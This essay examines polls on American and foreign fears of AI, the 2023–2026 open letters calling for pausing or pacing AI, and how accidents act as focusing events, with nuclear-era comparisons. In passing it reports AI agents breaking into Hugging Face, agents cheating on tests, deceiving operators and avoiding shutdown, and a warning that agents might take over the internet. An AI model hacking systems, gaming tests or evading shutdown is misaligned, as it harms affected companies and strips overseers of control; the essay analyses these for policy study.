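Surveys differ on whether people more familiar with AI fear it more or less. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that a Chapman University survey that year found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. But in a late 2024 YouGov poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it ending the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. Frequent users may have liked AI to begin with, and people who say they know a lot about it may have read more about its dangers.

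### Jobs and misuse come first

In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News also found more worry about misuse than about AI acting alone. Extinction came last among the five risks from the ABC poll that The Pulse of NH lists.

| Possible result of the growth of AI | Americans who see a high risk |
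|---|---|
| **AI hacking secure computer systems** | 73% |
| **Loss of many jobs** | 65% |
| **People unable to make decisions without AI** | 62% |
| **More economic inequality** | 54% |
| **Human extinction** | 33% |

Chapman University surveys Americans about fears of every kind. In spring 2026, AI harming the political process ranked third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. Both fears were about what AI would do to existing institutions, not about AI escaping control. The survey took place before the summer's incidents.

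A fear can be common and still have low salience, meaning that it carries little weight when people vote or make decisions. The Argument's poll measured both among the same voters. While 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. Most of the voters who named AI therefore did so for some other reason.

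Jain's headline says that these voters "don't care", but they may instead think that extinction is far off or that their vote can't prevent it. The Los Angeles Times article quotes a truck driver who brings up the film *Terminator* and then says he can do nothing to control where AI goes. His main worry is losing his job to self-driving trucks. Voters may also see no party to vote for on the issue, since about four in ten Americans trust neither Democrats nor Republicans to handle AI.

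### Slowing down, stopping and China

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, paid for a poll in which 64% of Americans said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or ever. Campaign groups can choose a wording that favours their cause, so it helps to compare this result with polls by universities and news organisations.

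These polls also show that Americans want to go slower, but they show less support for stopping. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted to pause and 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% chose to slow down while only 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated. Support for stopping seems to shrink when people can pick a milder option. The institute also asked about superhuman AI, which people may be more willing to prohibit than the "powerful AI systems" in Quinnipiac's question.

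Trump's main argument against slowing down is that China would gain an advantage. When Reuters/Ipsos asked which was more important for the United States, 73% chose making sure AI is developed safely and responsibly, and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say so.

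Politicians who favour a pause could easily read too much into these answers. A person can put safety first while assuming that the United States will stay ahead. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, but it didn't tell respondents that China might overtake the United States.

The case for pausing depends heavily on what the rival does, so pollsters measuring support for a pause would need to ask voters separately whether the United States should pause if China does and whether it should pause if China doesn't. A large majority might favor a joint pause but oppose a unilateral one.

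### The midterms of November 2026

The US midterm elections on 3 November 2026 tested whether worries about AI would affect votes. The most visible AI issue was data centres, which house the computers that companies use to train and run their models. Opponents of development won 40 of the 41 local ballot contests about data centres, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), written the day after the vote, counted 39.

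It is less clear whether AI affected the contests between candidates. Mills quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, whose firm Cygnal surveyed voters after the election. Reason discusses an earlier NBC News poll, and Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports NBC's exit poll. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives figures from AP-NORC and Gallup.

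| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Cygnal**, after the election | What drove people's vote | 1% AI |
| **NBC News**, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centres |
| **Gallup**, 1–19 October, registered voters | Issues extremely important to their vote for Congress | 30% data-centre construction |
| **AP-NORC**, 8–12 October, 1,119 adults | The most important issues in their vote | 35% AI |
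| **NBC News exit poll** | Factors that were crucial or major in their vote for Congress | 56% data centres |

The figure rises with the number of issues a person may choose. AI was important to many voters, but very few considered it the most important issue. Someone who voted mainly on the cost of living could also call data centres a major factor, especially if she blamed them for her electricity bill. In the AP-NORC poll, the figure was 35% for AI, compared with 85% for the economy, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran.

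Data centres may still have helped the Democrats, who won control of Congress. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line against data centres. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by survey researchers, reports an August poll of 1,000 adults in which people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. But people who had already turned against Trump may have turned against data centres because he supported them.

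Reason mentions a contrary finding that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so the issue no longer set the candidates apart. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", then announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres, but he still lost. His reversal suggests that politicians take opposition to data centres seriously, whether or not it decides elections.

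Little of the opposition to data centres seems to come from fear of losing control of AI. When the August survey asked opponents to explain their view in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Another 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and the industry, and only some of those would have had loss of control in mind. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental impact had grown over the previous year.

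Some observers think that people's views of data centres reflected a wider anxiety. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued that broader worries about AI influenced how people saw the centres. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard from voters who weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing, but felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control. That feeling is very different from the fear that an AI system will escape its developers, though the same person could easily have both.

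Enough local bans on building could slow American companies in the race, even if voters' motives had nothing to do with superintelligence. The companies could respond by building abroad, but shortly after the election Trump threatened to penalise those that did.

### Britain, the European Union and China

YouGov (2023), after six years of tracking, reports that the share of people in Britain who saw AI as a top threat to human survival rose ten points that year. In April 2026, before the summer's incidents, King's College London surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over and found that 41% were afraid of AI and only 24% thought it was positive for humanity. As in America, the more immediate fear was about jobs. The King's survey, which was mainly about work, found that 57% expected AI to cause widespread unemployment.

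The European Union's Eurobarometer survey has also focused on work. In results published in 2025, 84% of Europeans said that AI in the workplace needs careful management to protect privacy and transparency. This suggests support for regulation, but does not show whether Europeans expect to lose control of AI.

Polls in China find much more enthusiasm for AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. But someone can like AI products and still fear superintelligence. Ipsos cautions that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. Foreign organisations need official approval to run surveys in China, which limits what they can ask, and people may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes.

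Even an accurate poll would be a weaker guide to policy in China than in the United States, because China's leaders don't face competitive elections. They do pay attention to public discontent, and mass unemployment would probably worry them more than a fear of superintelligence that nobody expresses in public. American officials have very little evidence about whether Beijing is under popular pressure to slow down.

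## What open letters and expert statements change

Since 2023, scientists and AI company staff have repeatedly tried to raise perceived danger by signing public warnings. Roussel and colleagues treat these statements as a sign that the perceived harm from uncontrolled ASI is rising, which would make a moratorium more plausible. (Two of the seven work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised two of the main statements.) But a letter signed by people who were already worried may only record their worry. A letter affects the race if it worries people who were unconcerned, or if worried people act differently once they learn how many others agree.

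### From a pause to pacing

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter warned that competition was pushing companies to cut corners on safety. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, but the leading companies carried on training.

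Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), a single 22-word sentence. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The statement named a much worse outcome than most of the earlier debate had, but it didn't ask anyone to stop doing anything.

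The next major statement, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, went much further. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for such a ban. It would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require any group of more than 16 top-end AI chips to be kept in monitored buildings. Training DeepSeek's R1 model had already taken about four times that much computation. Scher and colleagues want the treaty but say the political will for it does not yet exist.

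By 2026 the warnings were coming from a wider range of people. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, had the backing of trade unions, Christian leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. On 28 July, soon after the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, AI company employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later 1,324, by Willison's count. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. The signers wanted a way to slow down if the need arose, but weren't yet asking anyone to do so.

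In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
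- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Later that month Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, asked governments to prepare for AI that improves itself. They want companies to report how much of their research is automated, and they want governments to be able to stop dangerous experiments and to have emergency plans ready. Hinton and Bengio were among the authors, as were Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The company authors signed in a personal capacity (InfoCom, *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»*, 2026).

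In October, 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to oversee advanced AI. *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), a Russian news report, lists three demands: cut models off from outside networks during tests, have independent experts supervise those tests, and keep a register of serious security incidents. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the end of November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence may become, with safeguards required before each increase.

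Over three and a half years, the best-known demands moved from stopping at once, to a ban, to slowing down under supervision, and the people making them came from closer to the centre of the industry. Both changes make the warnings easier for a government to accept, but the signers' closer ties to the industry also give it more reason to ask what they stand to gain.

### Changing what people believe

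A statement can persuade readers with evidence or with the names of its signatories. The sentence on extinction contains no evidence, so it relies entirely on the names. The paper by Chan and colleagues also offers evidence. It cites Anthropic's figures, according to which AI did 1% of the company's AI research with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. If AI could do all of this work, companies could run copies equivalent to millions of researchers, compared with a few thousand researchers today. The paper also explains what might prevent an intelligence explosion, such as a shortage of computing power or research tasks that prove hard to automate. An official new to the subject could learn a good deal from it.

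In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three online survey experiments, with 10,800 participants, that tested whether warnings about AI affect public opinion. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about immediate harms, which worried participants much more throughout. This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from problems such as discrimination. But survey experiments usually measure opinions within minutes, and the effect of a headline may fade within days.

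The polls suggest that the 2023 statements had no lasting effect on the public. YouGov found slightly less concern about AI ending the human race in November 2023 than just after the pause letter, and even less by late 2024.

AI researchers' views didn't change much either. Their median estimate of the danger in the AI Impacts surveys was the same in 2023 as in 2022, although some of the most famous people in their field had signed a warning in between. Researchers had probably heard the arguments before. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, experts' estimates barely changed after months of debate.

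Amodei's account of his own views also shows that a person can accept a danger as real for years before deciding that it calls for slowing down. He signed the statement on extinction, but he writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones. He does not cite a letter as a reason for changing his mind. He says he did so because AI progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

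Long reports can at least reach powerful readers. Axios' *First look* reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI development goes badly wrong. In July 2026 the same group asked the United States and China to agree on a verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios described the Trump administration at that point as having only just come round to the idea of AI safety, so whatever Vance took from the scenario did not quickly become policy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, defended recommending a good plan "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

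### Whether the experts agree

An official who can't judge the arguments can still ask whether most experts accept them. Open letters are poor evidence of such agreement, because they don't show what the people who didn't sign think. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a tally that compares the signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn.

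| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 546 | 9.8% |
| **OpenAI** | 350 | 3.3% |
| **Google and Google DeepMind** | 199 | 1.9% |
| **All three** | 1,095 | 4% |

These percentages probably understate support among the people who build the models, since the companies also employ recruiters and salespeople. Mowshowitz adds that senior figures signed at a much higher rate. Many others may have agreed but never got around to signing. Still, an official who reads that more than a thousand insiders are worried can't tell from that number how common the worry is. Some prominent experts remain unpersuaded. Yann LeCun did not sign the scientists' letter of October 2026, and described the incidents it cited as engineering failures rather than evidence of an existential threat.

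A random survey measures expert agreement much better than an open letter does, but politicians seem to find a famous name more useful. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for action in November 2026, he cited Hinton and "some of the world's leading scientists", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Few voters have heard of AI Impacts, but its survey, in which half of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or disempowerment, would have been better evidence.

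### Making the worry respectable

Statements may also encourage people who are already worried to speak up. The Center for AI Safety gave this as one purpose of its one-sentence statement, writing that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. A researcher who fears that colleagues will think she is a crank may speak more freely once Hinton has said the same thing in public.

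Company staff say more about AI's dangers now than they did. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which mentioned loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". Two years later the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI signed letters alongside their own staff. Several people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" soon gave much starker warnings. The signatories include Evan Hubinger and Marcus Williams, whose estimates of the risk of extinction were in the news in September, and Jacob Coxon, who then resigned from Anthropic. Alberto Romero writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that safety concerns went mainstream after Coxon resigned and posted about it.

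Signing the letter may have made people bolder, but bold people are also more likely to sign. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, counted 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones in a copy of the list made on launch day. Almost a quarter of the signers withheld their names, even though the letter was mild and two of their employers endorsed it. This suggests that speaking up still carries risks, though some of them may simply dislike publicity. Anonymous signatures add to the total, but they don't help a nervous colleague find someone who agrees with her.

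### Giving officials cover

Expert warnings make it harder to dismiss an elected official's call for a ban on superintelligence as science fiction. If she can quote a Nobel laureate, critics also have to answer the laureate. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by asking how many more engineers and scientists "need to warn us" before Congress acts. She called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

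Ansari and Sanders used the warnings to support their positions, but that doesn't show the warnings led them to those positions. Other officials relied on incidents instead. On 3 September 2026, five weeks after "Pacing the Frontier", the lawmakers behind three state laws on advanced AI published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They opened with reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies, which they called a "warning shot". An incident can also give officials cover for their positions, and critics can't dismiss it as a bid for publicity.

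Political cover from expert statements is also useless to an official who doesn't want to act. President Trump could have quoted the same experts, but he rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. Henna Virkkunen, who leads technology policy at the European Commission, answered the October letter by saying that the European Union's AI Act already gives enough protection.

### Common knowledge, in companies and between states

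The Center for AI Safety also wanted its sentence to "create common knowledge" of how many experts take the worst risks seriously. Two signers of "Pacing the Frontier" had similar hopes for that letter. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the companies see that the others also want to slow down.

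A public letter can make companies' worry about AI common knowledge in a way that private conversations can't. Suppose five worried companies are racing only because each wrongly assumes that the others are unconcerned. If all five chief executives sign the same letter on the same day, each company learns that the others are worried and that they know it is worried too. The companies may then be able to agree on a slowdown, even though none of them has changed its mind about the danger.

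In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting in outside evaluators, whatever its rivals did. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman called it a good idea and said OpenAI would do the same. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, notes that OpenAI has announced at least some form of the arrangement. This is the clearest case of a competitor changing what it did after a public statement. Altman might have agreed to it anyway after the Hugging Face attack, and admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing down. But it makes a later slowdown easier, because outsiders could check whether each company was keeping to it.

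The statements have had much less effect between states. Most signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" were employees of American companies, and some had reservations about slowing down that a Chinese reader would notice. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wrote that the United States should keep its lead and avoid slowing while its competitors advance. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China during any slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

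A worried state usually won't pause unless it has some confidence that its rival will too. "Pacing the Frontier" shows Beijing that many American engineers are afraid, but it gives little evidence of whether Washington would pause, and Trump's answer to Amodei suggested that it would not. The warning would become common knowledge between the two states only if it came from people who can speak for both governments.

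### The charge that signing is cheap

Critics point out that companies sign warnings and then carry on developing AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Limiting every company's speed would benefit the one in the lead. Amodei says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers could do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

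The record gives the critics some support because company leaders have mostly backed statements that would require little sacrifice from them. The guide *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that Elon Musk was the only AI company leader who supported the pause letter.

| Statement | What it asked of AI companies | Company leaders who supported it |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause letter, 2023** | Stop training the most powerful systems for six months | Elon Musk |
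| **Sentence on extinction, 2023** | Nothing specific | The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| **"Pacing the Frontier", 2026** | Nothing yet; it asked the US government to help develop the tools | Amodei; OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it |
| **Amodei's essay, September 2026** | Let in evaluators, then agree on limits | Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind |

A signature is better evidence that a chief executive is worried when signing requires a sacrifice. Suppose an observer thinks an executive is equally likely to be truly worried or just keen to look responsible. If 90% of the worried executives and 60% of the others would sign a statement that asks nothing of them, a signature should raise the observer's estimate that this executive is worried from 50% to only 60%. If the statement requires a large sacrifice, so that 40% of the worried executives and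 only 2% of the others would sign, a signature should raise the estimate to 95%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a government should learn little about company leaders from the sentence on extinction, which asked nothing of them. It can learn more from university scientists, who have no AI models to sell, though they may still enjoy the attention.

The companies' defence is that continuing to build AI doesn't prove they were insincere. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view among AI leaders that a slowdown may soon be needed, but that no company can slow down alone without falling behind. Scher and colleagues, who are not allies of the industry, also say the companies face a collective action problem. They estimate that if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about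 six months. In a coordination game, even a worried company will race as long as it expects the others to.

This defence is sound, but it suits a company that isn't worried at all just as well. One way to tell whether a company is worried is to look at what it gives up without waiting for its rivals. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times sacrificed revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He isn't neutral, but outside evaluators could in time confirm or contradict such claims. Musk was more relaxed about pacing, saying that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. By early December OpenAI had a newer frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

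Proposals with specific numbers would be a better test of whether signatories mean what they sign. OpenAI has suggested tracking progress by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and has published the figures for its own base models over time. If companies agreed on how fast perplexity could fall, outsiders could see who was breaking the agreement.

### Signers who want different things

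The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" made the same request for different reasons. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they "don't actually agree with each other." Seventy of the 1,134 people on the launch-day list left public comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is "locked in a deadly race" and has to slow down to survive. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't believe the current pace is dangerous yet, but wants the option to slow down later. Francesca Surraco, also of Anthropic, listed risks to safety, jobs, democratic institutions and the environment, and wants binding regulation now. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good if done carelessly, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.

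Mowshowitz argues that it was right to let people sign the statement if they thought preparations were needed, whatever they believed about extinction or about slowing down today. Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would very probably kill everyone, objects in Mowshowitz's post to the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspects that ordinary readers will take it to mean AI models that sometimes break out of a test, while many signers have in mind AI that could replace humanity.

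Mowshowitz has the stronger argument about this letter's request. Governments can fund research on verification without deciding what it is for, and Gao and Sawyer can both support that. But the letter isn't evidence that its signers think catastrophe is likely, because many of them would deny it. The trouble will come when the tools are ready and somebody has to decide whether to use them, because Gao would presumably say yes at once and Sawyer might say no.

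The sentence on extinction has the opposite weakness, because it states the reason plainly but its signers could support anything from a ban on superintelligence to more research funding. Scher and colleagues cite it in support of their proposed treaty. Amodei signed it too, but in November 2026 he called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Unmet demands and repeated alarm

Open letters have a poor record of getting people to do what the signers requested. There was no six-month pause in 2023, and no government has banned superintelligence. Governments began holding summits on AI safety in November 2023, but neither of that year's statements had included a request for one. In September 2026, American AI companies signed an accord with the White House that supports steps similar to Amodei's outside evaluators, but it is voluntary and has no means of enforcement.

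Supporters can reply that the first letter on a subject rarely succeeds but makes the next one easier to write. The pause letter did put the idea of slowing down into public debate, and Amodei still felt he had to answer it three years later. But if supporters credit the letters with every success and say after every disappointment that it's too early to judge, no outcome could count against the letters. The October 2026 letter calls on companies to cut their models off from outside networks during dangerous tests, and it is easier to judge because this request is specific enough to check whether companies have met it.

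Public concern fell between 2023 and late 2024, which fits the worry that people stop listening after too many warnings. But concern was higher again by September 2026, when warnings were more frequent than ever, so repetition can't have made people ignore them permanently. People may have relaxed because ChatGPT turned out to be useful and nothing terrible happened, then paid attention again when something alarming happened.

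Warnings that give dates carry a greater risk, because they can be discredited if the date passes without a disaster. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. In November Common Dreams reported Hinton's warning that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. If the internet has not been taken over by the autumn of 2027, opponents will quote both men. They could fairly answer that they were describing what might happen if nobody acted, and that people did act. But voters may not be willing to listen, because a danger that people have prevented looks much like one that never existed.

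### Letters and stronger models arrive together

The effects of these statements are hard to measure, mainly because people write them when AI has just become more impressive. The pause letter came out in the same month as GPT-4. "Pacing the Frontier" followed a summer of rapid progress and a widely reported break-in. If officials became more worried in August 2026, the letter, the new models or the break-in could have been the cause.

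The US government had also begun to act before the employees asked it to. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. Fortune suggests that the careful wording of "Pacing the Frontier" may have been a response to these actions, so government policy may have influenced the letter as well as the reverse.

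Even people who say a letter changed their mind can't always say by how much. When "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, Kokotajlo revised his published forecasts and became more hopeful that the world would slow down. He said the change was largely a response to the letter but also reflected other evidence from the previous two months.

Experiments can separate the effect of a message from that of the news around it, because researchers decide at random who sees the message. This works for testing whether a headline frightens people, but common knowledge is much harder to test this way, since a letter creates it only by reaching everyone at once, leaving no comparison group. Researchers could run a small-scale test with pairs of players in a racing game. In some pairs, they would warn each player privately. In others, they would read the same warning aloud to both players together. If the second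 group held back more often, the difference would be due to each player knowing what the other had heard.

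## What accidents and near misses do to perceived danger

Officials who have ignored an argument for years can find an event much harder to ignore. Eight weeks of debate barely changed the views of the Forecasting Research Institute's worried and sceptical forecasters. But in July 2026, members of Congress had a bill ready two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

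Even an official who can't imagine AI escaping from its developers can picture a company finding an intruder on its servers. Everyone also hears about such an event in the same week, so it creates the common knowledge that open letters are meant to produce. Reporters then ask officials what they intend to do about it, so officials who say nothing are choosing not to answer.

The event doesn't have to provide much new evidence. Five months before the break-in, *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) listed seven warning signs, such as deceiving operators and avoiding shutdown, and reported that all seven had already appeared in experiments, research or products. Two simulated crises at the Institute for Security and Technology, the American think tank where the three work, had shown how little policymakers knew about the subject.

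### Focusing events

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a neglected problem. John Kingdon coined it in 1984, and Thomas Birkland later made it precise enough to measure. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out Birkland's definition. The event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must harm a particular place or group, or reveal that such harm is possible, and policymakers and the public must learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance which ones will matter.

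Many accidents never lead to new policy. In Kingdon's account, policy can change when people have noticed a problem, somebody has a solution ready, and the political mood favours it. A disaster supplies only the problem. DeLeo and colleagues add that one event is rarely enough, and that the chance to act usually comes after experience has built up. Events have more effect when they are severe, or when officials can call them unforeseeable and so respond without accepting blame. The chance lasts only while the press and the public are paying attention.

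Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 did visible damage and ended 14 years of deadlock in Congress, according to the distributor Woodslane's summary of the book. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to less change, because its effects were intangible and people had already taken sides on nuclear power. DeLeo and colleagues warn that even when a law follows a disaster, it may only give existing programmes more money.

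### Castle Bravo and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but it yielded 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached Marshall Islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. A Japanese biophysicist wrote to the US Atomic Energy Commission to ask how to treat the fishermen for radiation sickness, in a letter shown in a National Park Service exhibit.

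The historian Toshihiro Higuchi tells the magazine Distillations that the test made people realise contamination could reach them "through our food, our water, and our air". A month after the test, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing, and the Eisenhower administration briefly considered one but carried on. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, more tests in the same series followed, and the United States conducted 67 in the Pacific between 1946 and 1958. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did not sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty until August 1963, more than nine years after the accident.

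Those nine years also included a pause in testing by the three countries, which began in 1958 and ended when the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. Mothers learned that their children's milk contained radioactive material. In 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to war. Ploughshares' *Sixty Years Under the Shadow of Castle Bravo* reports a speech in which an American official mentioned both the milk and the crisis before turning to President Kennedy's call for a ban. National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* claims only that Bravo "helped spark" the movement that led to the treaty. That seems right, since Bravo gave campaigners an issue but it took later events to make governments settle it.

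The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. Both superpowers kept testing underground and building weapons. Fear of fallout had led to the treaty, which addressed fallout but did little to slow the arms race. If AI follows the same pattern, an accident during a test will lead to stricter testing long before it slows the race.

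Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, argue that governance often follows when people perceive an extreme risk. They attribute the 1972 ban on biological weapons to pressure from governments, scientists and health organisations. If they are right, governments sometimes act on fear without waiting for an accident.

### The near misses of 1983

The superpowers had several scares in the autumn of 1983. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. On 26 September the Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. In November NATO rehearsed using nuclear weapons against an imaginary Soviet invasion, in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* gives the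 popular account of what followed, in which the Soviet Union went on high nuclear alert and an American general, Leonard Perroots, may have prevented a war by not responding.

Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, calls the war scare over the 1983 NATO exercise Able Archer a myth. He searched the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies and found that their officials had watched the exercise calmly. The Soviet project for detecting a surprise attack, which supposedly raised the alarm, was still far from working. Miles acknowledges that many other historians believe the danger was real. Nate Jones, who edited a book of documents on the exercise, suggests in Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) that files still classified could show war was even more likely than people think, though the author he was answering replied with "very much doubt".

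Perceived danger depends less on whether the near miss happened than on whether leaders believed it had. Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer secretly working for Britain, passed on documents showing that Soviet officials had thought the exercise was a prelude to attack. According to Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021), top CIA officials dismissed the Soviet "war scare" as propaganda for more than a year, but President Ronald Reagan took it seriously. Miles accepts that some people in the West may have come to believe in the near miss, but thinks they were wrong.

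The effect of the television film *The Day After* is easier to document. The film showed Soviet nuclear weapons destroying Lawrence, Kansas, and Reagan wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He had already called for the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons that March, so the film may have strengthened an existing wish. After seeing it, he still sent new missiles to Europe in November.

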